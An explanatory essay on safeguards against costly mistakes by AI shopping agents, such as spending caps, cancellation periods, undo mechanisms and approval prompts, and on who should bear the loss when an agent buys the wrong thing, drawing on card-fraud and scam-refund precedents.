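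Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that can work on a schedule, is designed to ask before it buys. But Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. In the Chrome browser, Gemini may hand control to the user for the final payment. But Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes, and says the user is responsible for them.

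A model that can misread whether a purchase is refundable can also misjudge when to ask the user to confirm it. Confirmation is more dependable when ordinary software enforces it, for example in a wallet that blocks payment until the user approves. Software can also check that nothing has changed since the approval. In one checkout service Google has described, the user reviews the product, the seller and the total before an agent places the order. If the price rises between the review and the order, the purchase fails and the user pays nothing.

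### Spending caps and separate funds

A spending cap limits the loss even when the consumer isn't monitoring the agent. Robinhood combines a cap with a separate account for the agent's money, American Banker reports. An expert interviewed by Kiplinger recommends a dedicated checking account with a small balance. In May 2026, Google announced in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* that users would be able to limit an agent to particular brands, products and amounts through the AP2 protocol, starting with Gemini Spark.

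An agent with a $400 limit on each purchase could still place five orders and spend $2,000. A separate account holding $500 would cap the total at $500, provided the account allows no overdraft and has no automatic top-ups. But a family planning a $2,000 holiday would have to put $2,000 in the account, and would then have little protection against smaller mistakes.

A spending cap doesn't help the buyer recover money spent within the limit. Using a debit account may make recovery harder, since US credit cards give the buyer more grounds for a dispute than debit cards do. A virtual credit card number with its own limit provides both the cap and the credit card's dispute rights.

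### Time to change one's mind

Customers who use Auto Buy, Amazon's price-watching tool, tick a box in advance to allow the purchase and then have 24 hours to cancel before the order ships, according to fine print quoted in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*. Techlicious also reports a 24-hour cancellation period. Cancelling at this stage costs the store very little because it has no parcel to bring back or opened box to resell at a discount. But the delay helps only customers who notice the order in time.

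Card payments already allow a delay between the order and the charge, which agents could use to reverse purchases. When a consumer orders the blenders, the issuer can reserve $180 of their credit, and the store often collects the money only when it ships. If the store cancels the order before then, it releases the reservation and the consumer doesn't have to wait for a refund. On a debit card, the reservation ties up money the consumer may need.

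The reservation gives the consumer no right to cancel, because the seller decides whether to collect. An agent provider could arrange for stores to wait 24 hours and accept cancellations until then. None of the main consumer agents appears to offer this. Such a delay would be harder to arrange for non-refundable hotel rooms, which hotels often charge for immediately.

Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the purchase. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, began in 2004 by doing this for shoppers on the Taobao marketplace, who had little reason to trust unknown sellers. Escrow works well against a seller who ships nothing, but its usefulness for an agent's mistake depends on the conditions for releasing the money. If the hotel only has to provide the room it described, it receives the $620. If the room must also match a signed record of the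 consumer's conditions, the third party can return the money when it doesn't, but few hotels would agree to that without something in return.

The agent can also choose an offer that is already refundable, which is the only measure here that gives the consumer a right to cancel without any new system. As far as their published descriptions show, the main agents don't prioritize refundable offers unless the user asks for them.

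The table applies these measures to a consumer who wanted a refundable room for at most $400.

| Measure | Agent picks a non-refundable room at $620 | Agent picks a non-refundable room at $390 | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before paying | Consumer will probably notice the price | Helps only if the screen shows the cancellation terms | Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| $400 spending cap | Blocks the booking | Allows it | Robinhood; planned for Gemini Spark |
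| 24 hours to cancel | Full refund if the consumer notices in time | Same | Amazon's Auto Buy, for goods |
| Reserving money on the card | Easier refund, but only if the hotel agrees to cancel | Same | Common at stores, but not as a review period for agents |
| Third-party holding | Helps only if the consumer's conditions control the payment | Same | Apparently none of the main agents |

### Payments that are hard to recall

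Purchases are harder to reverse when the agent doesn't pay by card. In November 2026, an AI agent in a UK trial bought nine pizzas, paying directly from a bank account, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*.

A shop that accepts cards has agreed, through its bank, to rules that let the card issuer take the money back. Instant transfers usually involve no such agreement, so the shop's bank generally can't return the money without the shop's consent. Sellers value this because they can ship goods without worrying that the payment will be reversed.

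Some countries have added protections for bank transfers, but these don't help a consumer whose agent buys the wrong product from a legitimate seller. UK banks must refund many people whom criminals trick into sending money. Banks in the euro area must compare the payee's name with the account number before they send a transfer, which can stop a payment to the wrong person.

A payment in digital currency is an entry in a ledger copied across many computers. Once the network has confirmed the entry, no bank or card company can remove it, and only someone with the recipient's private key can send the money back. The issuers of some dollar-pegged currencies can freeze an account, but they do so mainly for courts and the police, and a freeze doesn't return the money to the payer.

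A seller can still refund either kind of payment by sending the consumer a new payment, so the consumer depends on the seller's cooperation or on a legal claim against it. An agent that can choose how to pay should normally use a credit card for expensive purchases.

### Undo in computer science

Computer scientists have long studied how to undo a task after some of its steps are complete. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a method for databases. A long task, which they call a saga, becomes a series of short transactions *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T<sub>n</sub>*. Each has a compensating transaction *C<sub>i</sub>* that makes up for it. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, so the full sequence is

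*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T<sub>j</sub>*, *C<sub>j</sub>*, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

Suppose an agent books a hotel room, then a flight, and then finds that no hire car is available. It cancels the flight and then the room. Cancelling doesn't always recover all the money, since the airline may keep a fee, so it makes sense to book the refundable parts of a trip first and the non-refundable part last. An agent that starts with a non-refundable flight may find that every hotel is full and lose the fare.

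*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM (2025) writes the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS records its agents' actions, and a separate "Undo Agent" reverses them when a measure of severity gets worse. Both systems need a signal that something has gone wrong. If an agent books the wrong room, every step has worked, so nothing triggers the cancellation unless the consumer notices the mistake or some other check detects it.

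Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people should judge the result of an agent's action, because it's often easier to check what an agent has done than what it proposes to do. Checking afterwards is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result or knows that the damage is limited, so their system offers both an undo function and what they call damage confinement.

To undo an action, GoEX looks up the reverse action in a table. If the table has none, GoEX prompts a language model for one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once about each new action. One such error is tolerable for a chat message but not for a $620 booking. Developers can instead fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. Similarly, a provider could restrict its shopping agent to stores whose cancellation process it has tested.

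GoEX can also leave a database change unfinished until the user accepts it. A store that waits before collecting a card payment does something similar. Patil and colleagues suggest that online services offer "dry runs", which show what an action would do without carrying it out. In a dry run, a hotel could return the full price and cancellation terms, and the agent could compare them with the consumer's request before booking.

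Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. For these, GoEX gives the agent login details only for the services named in the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give it access to the user's bank account. Patil and colleagues note that someone might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to their bank account. The limit is crude, however, because it doesn't stop an agent with permission to book hotels from making an expensive booking.

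### How well undo works in tests

Most of the recent research is about restoring software. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, while other systems rewind a web browser or a set of files. This is the easier part because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains, developers can always erase what an agent has in memory but can only sometimes reverse its effects on the world. For example, erasing an agent's memory of booking a hotel room does not cancel the booking. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is especially rare.

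*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a fault that can lead to duplicate orders. The agent sends a payment, the other system completes it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent's software simply tries again, the customer pays twice. The researchers ran each of 12 tasks in simulated business systems, with and without this fault.

| Models | Success without the fault | Success with the fault, among runs that succeeded without it |
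|---|---|---|
| Two small Llama models, all recovery methods | 83.5% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, simple retry | 79.1% | 21.5% |

With simple retries, the Llama models renewed a subscription twice in 60% of trials and sent a bank transfer twice in 35%. Attaching a unique key to each request let the receiving system recognize and ignore repeats, which eliminated the duplicates in both payment tasks. When all 12 tasks supported such keys, Gemini and GLM recovered in 97% of cases, with no duplicates.

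A store that supported these keys could prevent a second blender order when its checkout page stalls. The store has to check the keys, because in the tests they had no effect on systems that didn't. They also wouldn't help if the agent placed a new order with a new key. Sah and colleagues did not test compensating transactions, so the results don't show how well agents can cancel a finished purchase and get a refund.

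Waghmare and Sufi tested how often an agent would have to ask permission if it paused before actions that are hard to reverse. They applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.57 times per run. Under a much simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes something, it would have asked 1,895 times. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore didn't reduce interruptions, but it did catch more attacks. The researchers could link an attack to a particular action in 29 runs. Their rules would have paused the agent in all of them, and the simpler rule in 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a web page visit as a possible information leak.

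It can also be hard to judge how reversible an action is. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of the project's draft ratings with AI help and agreed with only 75 of 148. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer thought the action was harder to undo than the draft rating indicated. The reviewer declined to rate two more tools, both involving payments, for lack of evidence.

### When an agent should ask

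The pause rules in that test took no account of how much money was at stake. A better rule would compare the cost of interrupting the consumer with the loss that the interruption is likely to prevent. Let

- *p* be the chance that the agent has made a mistake,
- *L* be the loss if it has,
- *r* be the share of that loss the consumer would recover anyway,
- *q* be the share of mistakes the consumer would notice when asked, and
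- *c* be the cost of asking, mainly the consumer's time and attention.

Asking saves money only if there is a mistake, the consumer notices it, and they couldn't have recovered the loss later. The agent should therefore ask when

*q* · *p* · (1 − *r*) · *L* > *c*.

The table uses invented figures: a 2% chance of a mistake, an 80% chance that the consumer notices it, and a cost of $0.50 for each question.

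| Purchase | Loss | Recoverable share | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable hotel room | $620 | 0% | $9.92 | Yes |
| Two blenders, returnable for $10 postage | $180 | 94% | $0.16 | No |
| The same blenders, sold as final | $180 | 0% | $2.88 | Yes |
| Small household item | $15 | 90% | $0.02 | No |

With these figures, the agent should ask the consumer whenever they could permanently lose more than $31.25. Price alone is a poor guide, since the same $180 order justifies asking at one store but not at another.

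The recoverable share has to reflect what consumers actually do. If half of them would never return the blenders, and the blenders are useless to them, the average unrecovered loss rises from $10 to $95. Asking the consumer then saves $1.52 on average, so the agent should ask after all. Likewise, a refundable room helps only if the consumer notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline.

The chance of a mistake should also depend on the task, because agents do worse on bookings than on ordinary shopping. If that chance fell to 0.1%, asking the consumer about the $620 room would save just under 50 cents on average and would no longer be worth the interruption. Few providers could show that their agents are that reliable.

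### Prompts that nobody reads

People often approve things without reading them, which lowers *q*. If consumers noticed only 10% of mistakes, the agent should ask only when the possible loss exceeded $250. Unnecessary questions lower *q* further, because people learn to approve requests automatically. At the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's test, someone who gave an agent 50 harmless tasks would get about 79 requests for approval.

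The content of the question matters as much as the number of questions. If the screen leaves out the cancellation terms, the consumer can't notice that the room is non-refundable, so *q* is zero for that mistake and asking doesn't help. A summary of the order is better, but the consumer still has to compare it with what they wanted. Showing the conflict directly would be better still: "You asked for a refundable room. This one is non-refundable." Ordinary software could produce that message whenever the consumer's conditions and the hotel's terms are both in a form it can compare.

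An agent could group small purchases into one daily list, which the consumer reviews while they can still cancel any of them. The consumer would be interrupted once a day instead of a dozen times, but deliveries would take a day longer.

### Scarce tickets, cancellations and the price of flexibility

Waiting for the consumer's answer can cost more than it saves. Suppose a non-refundable concert ticket costs $200 and is worth $300 to the consumer, and there is a 10% chance that it will sell out before they reply. The delay costs $10 on average, which brings the cost of asking to $10.50. With the same error figures as before, asking saves $3.20, so the agent should buy the ticket immediately.

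The consumer can reduce the risk by approving narrow conditions before the sale opens, such as the date, the section and the highest price. Many ticket sites also hold the chosen seats for a few minutes while the buyer pays. This makes it worthwhile for the agent to ask for approval, provided the consumer answers before the hold ends.

Sellers object that easy cancellation is expensive for them. A store that waits 24 hours has to keep the blenders in stock for someone who may not want them. Agents could make this much worse by reserving rooms at five hotels, continuing to search for a better price, and canceling four or five of the bookings at the last minute. Few people would go to that trouble themselves. Hotels might respond with deposits or earlier cancellation deadlines, which would also affect guests who book without an agent. Providers could prevent some of this by stopping their agents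 from holding several rooms for the same person and night.

Consumers also pay for flexibility. Suppose a room costs $390 with a refundable booking and $340 without one. If the agent has a 2% chance of booking the wrong date, and the consumer would notice 80% of such mistakes in time to cancel, the right to a refund saves them about $5.44 on average, which doesn't justify paying an extra $50. But if there is also a 20% chance that the trip will fall through, the refundable booking saves roughly another $68 and becomes the better choice. An agent that always chose refundable rooms would waste money for people who are certain to travel. They would do better to take the cheaper room and check the dates before the agent pays.

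## Who should bear the loss

When an AI agent misreads a clear instruction, the best argument for making its provider pay is that the provider could usually have prevented the mistake more cheaply than the consumer, the bank or the seller. But consumers need someone who will refund them quickly, and some might become careless if mistakes never cost them anything. Earlier decisions about who bears losses from stolen cards and payment scams suggest that companies do more to prevent losses they have to bear, and that refunds need not cause a large rise in claims.

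### The case for each payer

The industry is divided over who is responsible when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Faulkner, 2026) reports a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders by Darwinium, the fraud-prevention company Faulkner runs. Of those surveyed, 39% chose the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. Many of them presumably work for banks or merchants, which may help explain why AI providers came first.

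One argument for leaving the loss with consumers is that they chose the agent, benefit from it and can limit what it spends. Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, illustrates the present rule in Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026). If someone gives a friend a card to buy a sandwich and the friend buys a Tesla, the cardholder can't ask the bank for the money back. The comparison is less convincing for software because a shopper can't look up how often an agent makes mistakes and may have little claim against its provider, whereas the cardholder could have chosen a more honest friend and can sue the one who misused the card.

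Banks already handle disputes, expect to receive complaints about agents' mistakes, and can spread a loss over millions of customers. Chen told Backbase that consumer AI tools aren't built to put things right when they fail, and that almost every kind of payment involves a bank. But the bank can't see what the consumer asked the agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), large US banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. If banks had to pay for every agent's mistakes, they would have even more reason to restrict agents.

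Sellers already bear most fraud losses on online card sales. Ben Leventhal, who runs the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, told Kahn's panel that sellers would probably bear them on agents' purchases too in the meantime. His prediction covered only fraud, and it is harder to justify making a hotel pay for an agent's mistake when the hotel described its room accurately. But the seller can often undo the purchase at the lowest cost, by taking back a blender or reselling a room.

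Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, thinks AI developers should be directly responsible when transactions go wrong. He argues, according to the Korea Daily, that they can't break things and fix them later when real money is involved. A New York enforcement attorney took a similar view at the Clearing House conference in November. Demchak's bank would benefit from such a rule, but his argument has some merit. The provider trains or selects the model, tests the agent and decides when it must ask for approval.

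Relying on the provider alone has practical problems. A small company might go bankrupt after one faulty update, and a consumer who runs an open model on their own computer may have no provider to claim from. Insurance or a shared fund could cover the first case. One proposal would have US states license AI providers and require surety bonds, under which another company promises to pay if the provider doesn't.

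### What banks and consumer groups have asked for

The licensing idea comes from a symposium in autumn 2025 that brought together banks, technology companies, merchants, regulators and consumer advocates. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper written with the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarizes the discussion. It concludes that new laws are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary, and it suggests private rules that would bind everyone involved, including AI developers.

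Those attending also made more specific proposals:

- An industry body could certify agents, and payment networks could refuse uncertified ones.
- Consumers could dispute an agent's decision much as they dispute an error in a credit report, and see the data behind it.
- A law could ban providers from taking payments to steer agents toward particular sellers.
- Consumers could have contractual rights that no company's terms can remove.

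Each option has drawbacks. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that licenses to transmit money in 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years to obtain, a heavy burden for a start-up. A dispute system modeled on credit reporting could be too slow for agents that make many small payments. A small minority of those present wanted legislation, and some doubted that regulators could improve companies' behavior by shifting liability.

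The white paper ends by saying that those "in the best position to manage and minimize risks" must do so, but it doesn't say who they are. For misread instructions, that principle points to the AI provider, but for some payments made by hijacked agents, it could point to a bank.

Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published their own principles on September 22, 2026. In their report, the banks warned that consumers don't know whether anyone will protect them or whom to contact when an agent buys the wrong thing, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and explain more about how agents make decisions. They also want consumers and merchants to be free to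 choose among AI shopping services.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also called for an auditable record of the customer's request, the authority the customer gave and what happened before and after payment. But none of the proposals in these news reports covers who should pay for a mistake.

Consumer groups have been clearer about scams than about agents' mistakes. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, supported a 2024 bill that would have made banks refund people tricked into sending money to criminals. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, has asked payment apps for similar protection. It also works with Stanford researchers on Loyal Agents, a project that aims to make AI agents put users' interests first. These positions suggest that both groups would oppose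 making consumers bear the whole loss from an agent's mistake, but leave open whether the bank or the AI provider should pay.

### Who can prevent a mistake most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the standard economic test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should often place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing wrong. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later restated the test so that the loss falls on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

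For AI agents, the answer depends on the type of mistake.

| What went wrong | Cheapest party to prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a clear instruction | Provider | Test the agent and block orders that break stated conditions |
| The request was vague | Consumer, with the provider's help | Add a few words, or have the agent ask a question |
| The agent sent one order twice | Provider and store | Attach a unique key to each order and check it |
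| The seller's page gave false terms | Seller | Correct the page |
| A criminal took over the agent | Provider, sometimes the bank | Secure the agent, or stop an unusual payment |
| An agent the consumer built overspent | Consumer | Set a spending cap |

The test doesn't require preventing every mistake. If preventing one wrong blender order would cost $1,000, it is better to let the mistake happen and refund the buyer.

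It matters who is liable because consumers can't negotiate OpenAI's terms or compare agents' error rates. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if people could bargain at no cost, they would agree on the cheapest form of prevention whatever the law said. Consumers would then pay the provider to make its agent more careful.

### The same mistakes under different rules

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases a year and 100 of them are mistakes that cost $100 each, for a total loss of $10,000. The provider could spend $2,000 on a fix that would halve the number of mistakes and reduce the loss by $5,000.

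Suppose an agent's mistakes cost its customers $10,000, and a $2,000 fix would prevent half of that loss. A provider that has to refund every mistake would pay for the fix, because its total costs would fall from $10,000 to $7,000. A provider that refunds nothing would be spending $2,000 to save its customers $5,000. It might still do so to protect its reputation, but only if enough customers notice the mistakes and blame the agent.

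Consumers can gain from a refund rule even if the provider passes on the full cost in higher prices. In this example, the price would rise by 70 cents per purchase. Without refunds, consumers lose an average of $1 per purchase to mistakes, so the rule leaves them 30 cents better off on average.

Now suppose that full refunds lead some people to stop reading the approval screen, and 40 more mistakes get through. There are then 90 mistakes even with the fix. They cost $9,000, and the cost of the fix brings the total to $11,000, more than if nobody had received a refund.

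Having consumers bear a small part of each loss, called an excess, could restore some of their care. If a $10 excess prevented 30 of the 40 extra mistakes, the total would fall to $8,000.

| Rule | Does the provider pay for the fix? | Mistakes | Cost to consumers | Cost to provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refunds | No | 100 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Full refunds, careful consumers | Yes | 50 | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
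| Full refunds, some careless consumers | Yes | 90 | $0 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Refunds after a $10 excess | Yes | 60 | $600 | $7,400 | $8,000 |
| Refunds capped at $30, careful consumers | No | 100 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 |

The last row shows the danger of a low cap on refunds. If a fix costs *F* and prevents *n* mistakes, and the provider refunds *r* for each mistake, the provider gains from the fix only when

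*n* · *r* > *F*.

Here *n* is 50 and *F* is $2,000, so the refund must be more than $40. An excess of $10 leaves a refund of $90, which is enough. A $30 cap makes the refund too small, so the provider would rather pay the refunds than improve the agent.

These results depend heavily on how careless people become. If full refunds caused only 10 extra mistakes, the total would be $8,000, the same as with the excess. An excess would also give providers little reason to prevent mistakes that cost less than $10, because they would owe nothing for them.

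### Spreading losses and keeping the rule simple

Calabresi recognized that the law should spread losses as well as prevent accidents, since a loss does less harm when many people share it. Losing $620 could leave one family unable to pay the rent, while the same loss spread over 10,000 purchases adds about six cents to each. But this aim doesn't require the AI provider in particular to bear the loss, since a large bank or card network can spread it just as well.

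Spreading losses too evenly can weaken providers' incentive to prevent mistakes. Suppose ten providers of equal size pay equally into a fund that refunds consumers for all agent mistakes. If one provider spends $2,000 on the fix above, the fund saves $5,000, but that provider's own contribution falls by only $500, so it won't pay for the fix. To restore the incentive, the fund would need to charge each provider according to its record of mistakes, as insurers often do.

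Calabresi's remaining aim was to keep down the cost of running the system. Working out who should have prevented the order for two blenders could easily take more than $180 of an arbitrator's time. In 1987, the American legal scholars Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied similar ideas to bank payments. They favored simple rules that limit consumers to a modest share of the loss, partly because banks can spread losses and respond to them by improving their systems.

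A simple rule might grant redress only when the purchase broke a condition that the consumer had stated. A $620 booking against a $400 limit would qualify, as would a non-refundable room when the consumer had asked for a refundable one, but a badly chosen blender would not. Although the rule would sometimes be unfair to people who gave reasonable but imprecise instructions, it would settle many disputes with a simple check of the log.

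### What happened with stolen cards

In 1970 Congress limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. Issuers had to absorb the rest or pass it to sellers, no matter how careless the customer had been with the card. Card networks later went further and promised customers zero liability. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that the networks thought this was necessary to overcome people's fears about using cards. Such protection can therefore pay for itself if it attracts enough customers. Attracting customers may also be one of American Express's motives for its guarantee against agents' mistakes.

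In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. US banks had to refund the customer or prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer generally had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson argued that banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while US banks spent less on security but used the money better. The countries differed in other ways too, so the rules on who bore the loss may not fully explain these results.

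Card networks have also shifted losses without any change in the law. From October 2015, a US store that couldn't read chip cards generally had to bear the loss when someone paid there with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Visa reported that by December 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at stores that had installed chip readers. The readers presumably caused most of that drop, but the rule gave stores a reason to buy them. Criminals responded partly by moving to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help.

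These examples are some evidence that shifting liability works, despite the doubts raised at the symposium. It worked best where companies already knew how to prevent the loss. A provider can easily add a check that blocks payments above a limit, but it may have no reliable way to stop a model from overlooking an unusual condition. Liability for that kind of mistake would do more to spread the loss than to prevent it.

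### Refunds for scam victims in the United Kingdom

Until 2024, a British bank could often refuse to refund a customer whom a criminal had tricked into sending money, because the customer had authorized the payment. Many banks followed a voluntary refund code but applied it unevenly. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to refund most victims who sent the money by bank transfer within the UK.

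The victim's bank normally pays within five business days and recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, which the regulator lowered from a planned £415,000 shortly before the rules began. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, though not from a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. It can refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent.

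The even split gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Previously, that bank rarely had to contribute much, even though it had opened the criminal's account and could see the money arrive and leave.

Victims now get more of their money back. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the rules' first nine months, banks returned 88% of the money lost in the cases covered, or about £112 million. Victims of such scams recovered about 67% in 2023, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same payments.

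Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and invite false claims. There was no obvious surge in cases. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded 8% fewer cases of this type of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although the amount lost rose by 12%. These figures don't measure how carefully customers behaved, and many other things affect fraud, including banks' own checks and whom criminals target.

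A similar rule for AI agents might be expensive. Emerging Payments Association Asia's *Asia Pacific's Payments Industry Moves to Write Global Rulebook* (2026), a press release, cites a legal analysis that warns of significant costs for payment companies because agents can authorize payments so quickly. It also reports that Alipay's AI payment service handled more than 120 million transactions in one week in February 2026. If one in 10,000 had gone wrong, there would have been more than 12,000 mistakes that week.

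### The dispute over Zelle

Zelle is a US service for sending money instantly between bank accounts. Seven large banks own the company that runs it, Early Warning Services. Regulation E generally requires banks to refund customers when a thief breaks into an account and sends the money. If the thief instead persuades the customer to send it, banks treat the payment as authorized, and for years they usually refused to refund it.

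In 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren published data from three banks. Their customers had reported 35,848 scams on Zelle in 2021 and the first half of 2022, and the banks had refunded about 10% of them. Under pressure from Congress, Zelle changed its network rules in June 2023 to require refunds for some victims of criminals who pose as a bank, a business or a government agency.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning and three large banks in December 2024, alleging that their customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years because of inadequate protection. It dropped the case in March 2025 after a change of administration. New York's attorney general sued Early Warning that August. The 2024 bill that the National Consumer Law Center supported would have made the sending and receiving banks share the loss, but Congress didn't pass it.

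Faulkner sees Zelle as a warning to decide who is responsible before losses grow. The case also shows that redress can depend on whether a payment counts as "authorized". Victims of the same trick can get different results in the UK and the United States, because only the UK wrote a separate rule for authorized payments.

### How far a scam resembles an agent's mistake

In both situations, the consumer authorized a payment they didn't really want, and the rules on unauthorized payments offer little help. The hijacking of an agent is especially similar to a scam because a criminal ends up with the money. The British approach could work reasonably well for hijackings, with the AI provider also paying a share if poor security let the criminal in.

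An ordinary mistake by an agent differs from fraud because the money goes to an honest seller. There is no criminal's account to close, so making the hotel's bank pay half would not prevent anything. The UK rules exclude ordinary disputes with legitimate suppliers for similar reasons. An even split between two banks would also leave out the AI provider, the one company that could have made the agent more accurate.

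The loss is also harder to measure than in a scam. A scam victim usually receives nothing, while a consumer whose agent made a mistake may have two working blenders or a better hotel room than they wanted. Full refunds would tempt some people to keep the goods and claim the money. A fair rule would require the consumer to return or cancel the purchase where possible, as American Express does, and would reduce the refund if they had used it.

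On the other hand, an agent's mistake can be easier to prove than a scam. Someone tricked by a caller may have no recording of the conversation, but an agent can keep an exact copy of its instructions. And unlike most scammers, the agent's provider is a company that the consumer can identify and a court can order to pay.

### How a rule could come about

No bill before Congress appears to specify who pays when a consumer's AI agent buys the wrong thing. The regulators now examining banks' terms may decide that some are unfair, but that would not necessarily make AI providers responsible. In Europe, the proposed Digital Fairness Act deals mainly with what agents must disclose and when they must ask for approval. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some claims over harm from AI easier to prove but would not have guaranteed refunds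 for mistaken purchases.

Industry groups may be the first to set rules on liability. Emerging Payments Association Asia started a working group in July 2026, with HSBC as its founding member, to develop standards on liability for agents' payments. A group of payment companies has the expertise to write workable rules, but it may be tempted to leave the loss with consumers, who aren't members.

Card networks could change the result without legislation. Visa, for example, could require a registered provider to reimburse the issuer when the provider's agent exceeds the cardholder's instructions, instead of holding the cardholder responsible. The consumer with the $620 booking would first ask the hotel to cancel. If the hotel refused, it would keep its payment, and the issuer would refund the consumer $570, after a $50 excess, and collect that amount from the provider. The provider could contest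 the claim by producing a log that contained no $400 limit and no request for a refundable room.

Such a rule would cover only registered agents and card payments. That could encourage consumers to choose those agents, but it could also push providers toward payment methods with weaker protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may already favor new methods that avoid card fees, including digital currency. Legislators could prevent this by applying the same refund rule to every payment method and requiring providers to carry insurance in case they can't pay.
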